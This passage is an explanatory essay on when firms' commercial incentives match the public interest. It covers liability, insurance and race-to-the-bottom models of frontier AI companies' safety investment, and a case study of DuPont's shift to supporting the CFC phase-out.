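# When a company's commercial interest serves the public interest: evidence from clean energy, other industries and AI

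## What it means for a company's interest and the public's to coincide

A company's commercial interest and the public interest coincide when the company's most profitable decision is also the best one for everyone it affects, taken together. Economists have worked out the conditions for this mainly by studying product safety and pollution. The question now also arises in artificial intelligence, where private firms known as frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose models. The safety of those models depends first on what the firms choose to spend time and money on.

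Suppose a carmaker can fit three grades of brakes, and buyers understand brakes and will pay exactly what their own protection is worth to them. The invented figures below show, per car, the extra cost of each grade and the value of the injuries it prevents.

| Brakes | Extra cost | Harm prevented to the buyer | Harm prevented to others | Gain to the carmaker | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
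| Basic | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Better | $40 | $60 | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| Best | $90 | $90 | $60 | $0 | $60 |

The carmaker's private incentive (what it gains or loses by a decision) favours the better brakes, but the social interest (the total gain or loss to everyone affected, including the firm) favours the best ones. The whole difference comes from the safety of pedestrians and other drivers, which is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses almost the same case, a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens whose brakes might have taken longer to stop the car, endangering people both inside and outside it.

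Cars are also an example of a transition, in which one dominant technology or way of producing replaces another. As electric motors replace petrol engines, battery makers gain and makers of exhaust systems lose. Whether a firm profits from a cleaner or safer technology depends on what it already owns and knows how to make, so it often makes little sense to ask whether "the industry" profits.

### Customers, courts and regulators

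Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, wrote an early statement of this problem for AI. They argue that companies in most industries have three outside reasons to make safe products: customers, liability and regulation. AI companies have the same reasons, but they are weaker because each depends on conditions that AI makes harder to meet.

Customers push a firm towards safety if they can tell a safe product from a dangerous one and are themselves the people who would get hurt. They then refuse the dangerous product or pay less for it, and the firm's reputation suffers. But passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and buyers of a complex AI model are in much the same position. They could wait to see what goes wrong after release, which is tolerable if the failures are small but doesn't help if they are irreversible. The maker may not know whether the product is safe either, and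 so may take too few precautions in good faith.

Liability, which makes a firm pay for part of the harm it causes, works if victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm has the money to pay. Tracing harm is still a problem with AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility as spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and says much of the information about how companies manage risk stays private. According to the report, it is also unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.

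Regulation needs officials who can measure a risk, keep up with changes in the product and enforce rules on the firm. In 2019 Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI and worried that companies could move to a more lenient country. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. Keeping up is still hard because the best systems improve month by month, while major laws usually take years.

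All three pressures also depend on a firm expecting to stay in business, so that it fears losing next year's customers, paying next year's judgment or meeting the same regulator again. A firm close to bankruptcy has less to fear, and so does one that expects to beat its competitors outright. Askell and colleagues conclude that if one company's AI system leapt years ahead of the rest, customers and courts might do little to encourage safety, because the lead would be worth so much regardless of what either thought.

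Then there is rivalry. If releasing first brings a lasting gain in market share or capability (a first-mover advantage), time spent on testing has a price. Each firm may cut safety because it expects the others to, leaving all of them worse off, and this is what people mean by a race to the bottom. The 2019 paper is careful here. It grants that later entrants often do better than pioneers, and presents itself as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. It also asks why drug companies, which certainly care about speed, have not raced to the bottom. The authors' most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. (They go on to list five factors that help rivals cooperate.)

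The argument throughout treats companies as if they cared only about profit. Its authors describe this as a worst case, not as what they believe. Staff and founders have consciences, which mostly push them towards safety.

### Five ways an overlap can arise

Customers may pay for a benefit that goes partly to other people. Some drivers, for example, care about pedestrians and would pay extra for brakes that protect them. In the table, this would change the carmaker's decision only if buyers paid for more than two thirds of the protection that others receive. If they paid for half, the carmaker would earn $35 a car on the better brakes and $30 on the best, so it would still fit the better ones.

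A firm's interest can coincide with the public's when the firm bears the harm it causes. If the carmaker had to pay for every injury its brakes fail to prevent, it would rank the three grades as society does. The two-thirds threshold applies here as well, so making the carmaker pay for only half the harm would not change its choice. Sometimes a firm bears harm without any lawsuit, because the accident hurts the firm itself or its customers.

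A company may gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a law requires the best brakes, which cost one carmaker $90 and a less skilled competitor $130. The first carmaker earns less on each car but may win enough of the competitor's buyers to come out ahead. Economists call this tactic raising rivals' costs, and it is one explanation for the chemical company DuPont's support for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals that it made itself. AI companies now face the same suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that leading AI companies set safety standards together, under a narrow waiver from US antitrust law. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Gomez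 also has a commercial interest in the matter, though that doesn't make him wrong. When a firm benefits in this way, it profits from the burden on its rivals, and the most burdensome rule may not be the one that prevents the most harm.

The cleaner or safer technology may become cheaper. If the cost of the best brakes fell from $90 to $60, the carmaker would earn $30 a car on them and fit them without any law, lawsuit or change of heart. The best-known example is the fall in the cost of solar power. This looks like the most durable of the five, since it can outlast the policy that produced it, but somebody has to pay while the technology is still expensive.

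Finally, firms in an industry that expects legislation may turn to self-regulation, writing and enforcing their own rules in the hope that the government won't impose harsher ones. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes do this, with very mixed results. A firm's reward here depends on satisfying legislators, so it has reason to do just enough to satisfy them, and to stop when their attention moves elsewhere.

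### Direction and amount

The carmaker in the table and society both want safer brakes than the basic ones, but the carmaker stops at the better brakes and society would go on to the best. Their interests overlap in direction but not in amount. Arguments about corporate responsibility often treat agreement on direction as if it were agreement on amount. A company that points to its large safety budget has shown that it wants some safety, which hardly anyone disputes. The budget alone doesn't show whether the company wants as much safety as everyone else would want it to have.

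This pattern recurs in work on the economics of AI. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run a booking chatbot. When the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers, not the provider's. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and they will pay more for it. But because the two sides bargain over the fee, the provider collects only part of that value while bearing the full cost of its safety training, so it may invest too little. Competition, however, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each agency's gain comes at its rivals' expense. The paper is good evidence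 that customer pressure exists, but it covers only lower-impact errors and so doesn't show how well that pressure works against catastrophic risks.

Insurance gives a similar result. Insurers that cover AI companies have their own reasons to insist on precautions. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that insurers will secure only a minimum level of safety, below the efficient level, when the advantage of moving first tempts firms to hurry.

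The gap between a firm's interest and the public's depends on how much of the harm falls on outsiders. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms deciding how much capable AI to deploy when it exposes them to security breaches. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *L* the firm's own loss from it, and *e* the loss to outsiders as a multiple of *L*. The firm weighs an expected loss of *p* × *L*, but the expected loss to society as a whole is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. If *e* is zero, the two are equal and the firm's interest matches society's. If *e* is greater than zero, the firm deploys at least as much AI as is best for society, and possibly more.

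The value of *e* might be modest for an ordinary breach, but it could be enormous for a catastrophe, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that if a company's ability to pay caps the cost of a catastrophic failure, we should expect the company to give such failures too little weight. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the expected loss to the company is only $10 million, a hundredth as much (*e* is 99), even if the courts work perfectly and trace every dollar of damage to its source. The company would still prefer to avoid the accident, but its financial incentive to do so would be far too weak.

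### Three views

People who accept most of this reasoning still disagree about what to do, largely because they disagree about how big these gaps are in practice.

One view is that markets already reward safety well enough. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told a San Francisco conference in September 2026, "The market forces are already there, we don't need any new laws." Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ*, sets out his reasoning more fully. Huang argues that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one, that a company unsure of its product should hold it back, and that speed and safety are compatible. A week later, according to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, he told the interviewer Ezra Klein that AI labs unable to control their models should not ship them, and he supported auditors. Huang isn't neutral, since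 Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies build faster. But his position has some support, because firms do lose customers over bad products, and Askell and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed regulation can increase risk. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, makes a similar argument that relies on existing law. These arguments hold only if a company that causes harm loses revenue or is taken to court.

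A second view is that the overlap is real but policy has to create most of it. Askell and colleagues come close to this view, though they also put weight on agreements between companies. A companion essay, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives the example of air travel, where airlines benefit commercially because governments are vigilant about safety and investigate every incident in detail. Microsoft's request for regulation of facial recognition also fits, since a company might prefer to build in safeguards against misuse but find that they don't pay for themselves when no law requires them of anyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related argument about liability. He agrees with the investor Joe Lonsdale that AI companies should pay for the damage they do, but in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) he rejects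 using liability as an argument against regulation, because he thinks liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. Amodei's plan gives the government a much smaller part, since he wants it to grant the waiver but does not think it needs to join the companies' discussions. If this second view is right, companies' behaviour should change when rules and prices change, and revert when a government repeals the rules.

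The third view is that self-interest fails exactly where the harm would be greatest, so public authority must decide. In October 2026, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, and Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, make similar arguments for the United States. Rubenstein adds that the states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act. This position rests on the calculation above for a trillion-dollar accident. Bengio also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the good intentions of people inside the companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026),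 an open letter to AI researchers, he recalls that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to go on doing work he loved.

A public authority would not necessarily decide well. It would need to know what the companies know about their own systems, and at present the companies hold most of that information. It would also have to resist governments' wish to stay ahead of other countries, which Bengio and colleagues count among the pressures that can work against safety.

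## What economic models say about when a company chooses enough safety

Some economists have tried to work out when a profit-seeking AI company would take as much care as everyone else would want. They write down a simplified version of the company's decision, assign a payoff to each outcome and solve for the choice that earns the company the most. The answers are only as good as the simplifications, but economists using this method have to state what a result depends on, which people arguing about "racing" often leave vague.

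### One firm deciding whether to release

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, begin with a single developer that has an AI product and does not know whether it is dangerous. If the product is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1 and its customers gain C beyond what they pay. If the product is unsafe, it causes an accident that does harm D, and the firm is liable for L of that harm. All amounts are multiples of the profit from a safe product, so a harm of 100 is 100 times that profit.

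Let *p* be the probability that the product is unsafe. The firm has a 1 − *p* chance of earning 1 and a *p* chance of losing L, so releasing the product pays if

*p* < 1 / (1 + L).

For society the customers' gain counts too, and so does the whole of the harm. (The liability payment drops out, because it only moves money from the firm to the victims.) Release is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × (1 + C) is greater than *p* × D, which means

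*p* < (1 + C) / (1 + C + D).

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by 1 + C turns it into 1 / (1 + D/(1 + C)). This has the same form as the firm's limit, and the two are equal when

L = D / (1 + C).

That is the condition under which the firm's interest matches the public's. Suppose customers gain as much as the firm does, so C is 1, and an accident would cause harm of 100.

| Firm's liability | Highest accident probability the firm accepts | Highest accident probability worth accepting for society |
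|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

A firm that pays for a tenth of the harm accepts risks more than four times too large. But one that pays for all of it is too cautious, because it bears the whole loss and collects only half the benefit. It would hold back a product with an accident probability of 1.5%, even though people would on balance be better off with it. Full liability led the carmaker to choose the right level of safety for its brakes because buyers paid exactly what their own protection was worth, so C was zero.

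A court would struggle to apply this formula. Damages normally depend on what the victim lost, but the judge would also need to know how much all the satisfied customers gained. The formula is still useful because it shows that the more a product benefits people who don't pay for the benefit, the more full liability will discourage its maker from releasing it.

### When the firm cannot pay

Choi and colleagues let L take any value up to D, but a real company can pay no more than its assets, as with the trillion-dollar accident. We can use the alignment condition to work out where that cap begins to matter. Suppose a firm has assets of 20, C is still 1, and a court always sets liability at exactly the right level. The firm pays as much of that liability as it can.

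| Harm from an accident | Liability needed | Amount the firm can pay | Firm accepts up to | Society should accept up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.02% |

When the potential harm is small, the firm accepts only as much risk as is best for society. Once the right liability exceeds the firm's assets, the highest risk it will accept stays at 4.8% however bad the accident would be, while the best limit for society keeps falling. In the last row, the firm's limit is about 240 times the best limit for society.

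Compulsory insurance would increase what victims can collect, but Askell and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be too large for an insurer to cover either. They add that future generations might also suffer and cannot penalise a company today. So liability can be effective mainly for accidents that a firm could survive, or at least pay for.

### Testing first

Besides releasing a product or abandoning it, a company can usually test it for longer. Choi and colleagues add this option by giving the firm two periods. If the firm releases the product in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe product before the second. If the firm waits, it spends the first period on internal tests, which never find a safe product unsafe but may miss an unsafe one.

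Suppose the tests catch 80% of unsafe products and the firm cares equally about both periods. With the correct liability of 50 from the first table, the firm releases the product at once if the accident probability is below 2.4%. Between 2.4% and 9.1%, it tests the product and releases it if the tests find nothing. Above 9.1%, it gives up on the product. With a liability of only 10, the two limits rise to 11.1% and 33.3%. The firm would then release a product with a 5% accident probability without testing it, although testing first would be better for society. It would also test a product with a 20% probability and release it if the tests found nothing, although giving up on it would be better for society. The alignment condition is still L = D/(1 + C), which gives the right answer at both limits.

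Tests that catch fewer than half of unsafe products make no difference if the firm weighs the two periods equally. The firm either releases at once or never does, because a release teaches it much more than the tests would. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the firm can stop the harm by withdrawing a dangerous product, which is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice. If an accident cannot be reversed, finding out by releasing the product has no value to the firm, as Choi and colleagues note, and the case for waiting becomes stronger.

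### Adding a rival

Now suppose two firms have similar products, and the one that releases early keeps most of the market later. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this first-mover advantage in AI. Early users generate data that improve the model, customers find it hard to switch once an assistant has adapted to their habits, and a lab with the best model can use it to write the code for the next one.

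In the simplest version, tests are perfect, so a firm that waits one period learns for certain whether its product is safe. Suppose each firm has an independent 10% probability of an accident, liability is 9.5, and each firm gives the two periods equal weight. If one firm enters early with a safe product and the other joins later, the early one keeps 80% of the market. Firms that enter together split the market and any liability equally. The paper's formulas give these expected profits, with firm A's first in each pair.

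| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.495, 0.495 | 0.252, 0.688 |
| A rushes | 0.688, 0.252 | 0.470, 0.470 |

If both firms wait, there is an 81% chance that both products are safe, in which case each firm earns half the market, and a 9% chance that only A's is safe, in which case A earns the whole market. A's expected earnings are therefore 0.405 + 0.09 = 0.495. If both rush, their expected second-period earnings are the same, but they share an expected first-period loss of 0.05, because they have a 90% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9.5. Each firm's half of that loss reduces its expected earnings by 0.025, to 0.47.

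A firm that rushes alone bears the whole loss of 0.05, but it gets 80% of the market instead of 50% whenever both products are safe, which is worth 0.243. So A does better by rushing whether B waits (0.688 against 0.495) or rushes (0.470 against 0.252). The same is true for B, so both rush, and each ends up with 0.470 instead of the 0.495 it would have had if both had waited.

Competition can cause this rush even when liability is set exactly right. If C is 1 and an accident does harm of 19, the alignment condition gives a liability of 9.5, and a single firm with no competitor would wait, as society would prefer, so competition alone produces the rush. The damage in this example is slight, since early release brings society an expected benefit of 1.8 and an expected harm of 1.9. But if an accident did harm of 190 and neither firm could pay more than 9.5, the numbers in the firms' table would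 stay the same, while society's expected loss from the rush would rise from 0.1 to 17.2.

Raising liability above the aligned level, to about 14 in this example, could stop the race if the firms could pay it. But a lone firm facing that liability would be too cautious, so a liability rule that suits a competitive market would not suit a monopoly.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the first-mover advantage. If the early entrant kept only 55% of the market, rushing alone would earn 0.4855, less than the 0.495 from waiting together. But a firm that waited while its rival rushed would get 0.4545, less than the 0.47 from rushing too. Each firm would therefore do whatever it expected the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both rush a race driven by fear of missing out, and find that including such cases greatly widens the range of conditions in which a race to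 the bottom can occur.

Companies are also more likely to race when their technology is similar. An early lead is valuable mainly when the rival's product is also safe, since a rival with an unsafe product would drop out anyway. If two products share the same foundations and one is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, so the lead is worth more. In the example, if the two products were perfectly alike, a company's gain from being the only one to rush would rise from 0.243 to 0.27. Choi and colleagues think this describes AI, where many systems are built on a few underlying models.

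### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. A company whose product is similar to a rival's can let the rival release first, watch what happens and avoid the liability if things go wrong. If both companies wait for this reason, neither product is released.

This can happen only if the tests are imperfect, since otherwise a firm would have nothing to learn from its rival. Suppose the tests catch three quarters of unsafe products, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is again 10%. Suppose also that liability is 14 and an early entrant keeps 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each expects a profit of 0.144, and if both release, each expects 0.2. If only one releases, it expects 0.04, while its rival, which waits and watches, expects 0.36. Each firm now does better by waiting,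 whatever the other does, but when both wait they earn over a quarter less than if both had released. With liability set at the aligned level, society loses in the same proportion.

This is a valid objection to the idea that competition always makes AI companies rush, but it doesn't carry over well to the largest risks. One company has to release early for the others to learn from it, and if the harm is large enough, the model implies that society is better off when none does (provided the second period isn't weighted much more heavily than the first). Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the two firms go from racing to waiting too long as the danger rises, and finally reach a point where neither would release early even if they could coordinate. However, their general map of these stages assumes that liability equals the profit from a safe product, so it covers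 only accident probabilities above one half, and the order of the stages is more informative than where they begin and end.

### Speed against safety

Throughout this analysis, the firms choose only when to release their product. They can't spend more to make it safer, a limitation Choi and colleagues acknowledge. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) make spending on safety the central choice. Their firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of tasks at or above the human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings disaster.

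If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, although achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that does so.

A company can rationally join a race even if it expects a loss. Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, explained why in an account published by the school (2026): the other firms are racing, and a disaster would hit a firm whether it took part or not. In an invented example, AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster would cost every firm 300, and the firms already racing create a 40% chance of one. A firm that stays out expects to lose 120. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 42%,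 so it expects to lose 126 from a disaster, but it also gets a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no disaster, which is worth 11.6. Its overall expected loss is then 114.4, so it joins. Askell and colleagues had raised the same possibility in a 2019 footnote, suggesting that a company might think its own winning system worse than nothing and still prefer it to a rival's.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that even an enormous potential disaster will not deter firms from joining the race. A catastrophe that strikes everyone would hurt a firm whether or not it joined, so the risk cancels out when the firm compares its options. But only the part of the risk that would exist anyway cancels out. In the invented example, if a disaster cost each firm 3,000, a firm would expect to lose 1,200 by staying out and about 1,248 by joining, so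 it would stay out because joining adds two percentage points of risk. The argument is therefore strongest for a firm that believes its own conduct hardly changes the overall danger. It is doubtful that this belief is accurate for a leading AI company, which has an interest in holding it.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can also make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend part of them on safety, but they make it less safe when there are more. A government considering limits on computing power would therefore need to know whether the industry has more firms than the critical number.

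### When competition buys more safety

Competition has better effects in Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider, which covers a different kind of harm. Each agency can add its own safety training to the provider's, and one that prevents more accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others.

Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose the businesses sell moderately similar services, doubling the safety data halves the accidents that remain, and the businesses do the last of the safety training themselves. Competition then leads two businesses to aim for about 15% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five, the excess is about 53%. Each of the five still aims for about 17% less safety data than each of the two, because it has a smaller business to protect. The five businesses' target is also about 3% below the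 best level once consumers' gains from better and cheaper services are counted.

The provider's position is different because its training helps every business at once. The more customers it has, the more a safer model is worth to them in total, and with enough customers the provider may do so much training that the businesses do none of their own. It may still do too little, because each business negotiates its fee separately, even though together they would be willing to pay for more. The provider also invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage charges raise its customers' costs and shrink their business.

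Competition improves safety in this model but reduces it in the race to release, for two reasons. Safety here requires money but no extra time, so no company loses its lead by buying it, and the businesses that choose safety suffer directly when it is missing. However, the model covers only ordinary errors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but argues that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. A model of this kind can't show how much customers actually pay for safer AI, because that requires evidence.

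### How far the assumptions decide the answer

All of these models use assumed payoffs and rules, and none was estimated from data on real companies. They can show whether an argument is logically consistent, but not how likely a race is or how much harm it would do.

Whether additional competitors increase risk depends on how a model sets up the competition. Polborn (2025) studied competition for a prize in which reckless activity endangers everyone, with the wartime race for the atomic bomb as his opening example. He found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that adding more makes the players *less* reckless. In the AGI paper, which he co-wrote a year later, more firms mean more risk. The two results are compatible because the models describe different contests, but they could be used to argue either for breaking up the AI industry or for merging it.

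*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most precise numbers. It models three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, it takes 69 months and the probability falls to about 4%.

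The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, as Gan acknowledges. He took both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of competition until the labs in his model raced at the speed the scenario assumed. The model adds a comparison with a common rule and an estimate of how much of the extra risk comes from the commercial prize and how much from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. That split also depends on the inputs. By his averaged measure, the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. The common rule serves only the labs' joint interest and leaves out customers' benefits and the harm to everyone else, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best speed for society.

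Some conclusions depend less on these differences than others. A larger reward for being first makes rushing more attractive in both Choi and colleagues' model and Gan's, and it is hard to think of a sensible model in which it wouldn't. How large that reward is for AI companies is still an open question.

### What helps rivals hold back together

Firms in a race would earn more if they all slowed down, so they have a selfish reason to look for a way to do so. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make this easier. They treat each company as choosing between cooperating, which means maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, and defecting. The two-firm example fits their scheme if waiting counts as cooperation and *t* is the probability one firm assigns to the other waiting.

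| Factor | Meaning | Change that helps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm is more confident that the other will cooperate | Raise *t* |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | Raise the 0.495 from both waiting |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Raise the 0.252 from waiting alone |
| Low advantage | Exploiting the other's cooperation gains less | Lower the 0.688 from rushing alone |
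| Shared downside | Defecting together is worse | Lower the 0.470 from both rushing |

If a firm thinks the other will wait with probability *t*, its expected payoff is *t* × 0.495 + (1 − *t*) × 0.252 from waiting and *t* × 0.688 + (1 − *t*) × 0.470 from rushing. Rushing is better for every value of *t*. Even two firms that trusted each other completely would race, so appeals to trust would achieve nothing until something changed the payoffs. If the early entrant's market share fell from 80% to 55%, a firm would lose less by waiting while the other rushed, and gain less by rushing while the other waited. The outcome would then depend on trust, because a firm would wait if it put the chance of the other waiting above 62%.

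Customers, courts and regulators all influence safety by changing these factors. For example, buyers who pay more for safe products increase the shared upside, and fines reduce the advantage of cutting corners. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small cut in safety might be enough to win. They expect it to be easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly, because a firm that breaks its word can expect retaliation later. Very fast progress would weaken that threat by making the contest more like a single round.

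A company might also try to start the process alone. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think a convincing commitment to caution by one firm should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, however, when one lab holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls by much less than it would if the same rule bound every lab. The commitment also has to be believable, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge is difficult with AI, because an agreement to develop it responsibly may be too unclear for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it.

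## DuPont and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The US chemical company DuPont is the standard example of a polluter that came to support a ban on its own product. In the mid-1970s it was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. It owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont fought limits on CFCs for over a decade before endorsing a complete end to their production in March 1988.

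### From opposition to phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont responded by helping to fund a research programme costing $3–5 million, asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warning that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. According to Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont*, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman in 1975 calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

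DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs before the US government restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. A US ban on most aerosol uses took effect in 1978. Most European governments imposed no such ban, and US manufacturers lost sales equal to about 20% of the world market. This left them with excess capacity, so they could not raise prices in real terms for more than ten years. By 1987 CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue, at below-average margins, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

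DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the end of the 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs, DuPont helped organise a lobby group to resist. The pressure to regulate soon faded, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

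In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. CFC production was also growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a new review and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. That September DuPont announced its support for a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide, though the company still saw no immediate danger at current levels.

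Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required industrialised countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join. DuPont supported it but continued to oppose deeper cuts, and early in 1988 it rejected a request from US senators to stop making CFCs. Then, on 15 March, an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996.

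### Why DuPont changed course

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont saw a chance to turn a marginal business into a better one. The industry expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. Making them would take advanced engineering and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few firms could compete. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so the market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Refrigerator makers would probably not resist much, because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

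DuPont also expected strict US rules if it did nothing, and a ban in the United States alone would have repeated its experience with aerosols. A treaty would bind its European competitors too. This may partly explain why it fought the EPA's proposal in 1980 and backed an international limit six years later.

A DuPont manager testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the March 1988 decision to phase out CFCs. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, told the *New York Times* that he was doing something important and "it felt good" (Abbotts, 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*). He also saw "tremendous market potential" in replacing CFCs (Grey, 2017, *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*), and he may well have been sincere about both.

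DuPont made its announcement nine days after the panel's report, which supports the managers' account, as does McFarland's position as the panel's only member from industry. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had settled its direction in 1986 and that the new findings only made it move faster. They add that its vice-president for external affairs wanted the company to announce first and take most of the credit. Falkner points out that the panel's report did not prescribe any policy. DuPont could have defended the existing treaty as a reasonable precaution, as most companies that used CFCs did.

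These motives are hard to separate because each finding that made CFCs look more dangerous also made new rules more likely and substitutes more valuable. DuPont also had little reason to let CFCs damage its reputation, since they brought in only 2% of its revenue.

Falkner focuses more on the companies' power. Governments depended on them to develop replacements, which gave the companies great influence over what seemed feasible and how soon. But DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 and again in 1988, and each time governments found it easier to tighten the rules. In 1989 the German producer Hoechst went further than DuPont by setting itself a phase-out date of 1995.

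The producers could not control their customers either. Electronics companies had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, but after 1988 they found other ways to clean circuit boards, or stopped needing to clean them. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Sales to these customers had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and few of them bought a substitute from the company. In 1990, Congress also took some of the expected profit with a windfall tax on CFCs.

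Falkner concludes that the industry never found a solution that benefited everyone, while Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont and the other large producers benefited substantially. Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. DuPont may well have done worse than if nobody had ever regulated CFCs, but by 1986 its managers no longer expected that and were weighing a treaty against strict rules that applied only in the United States.

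### A rule that costs rivals more

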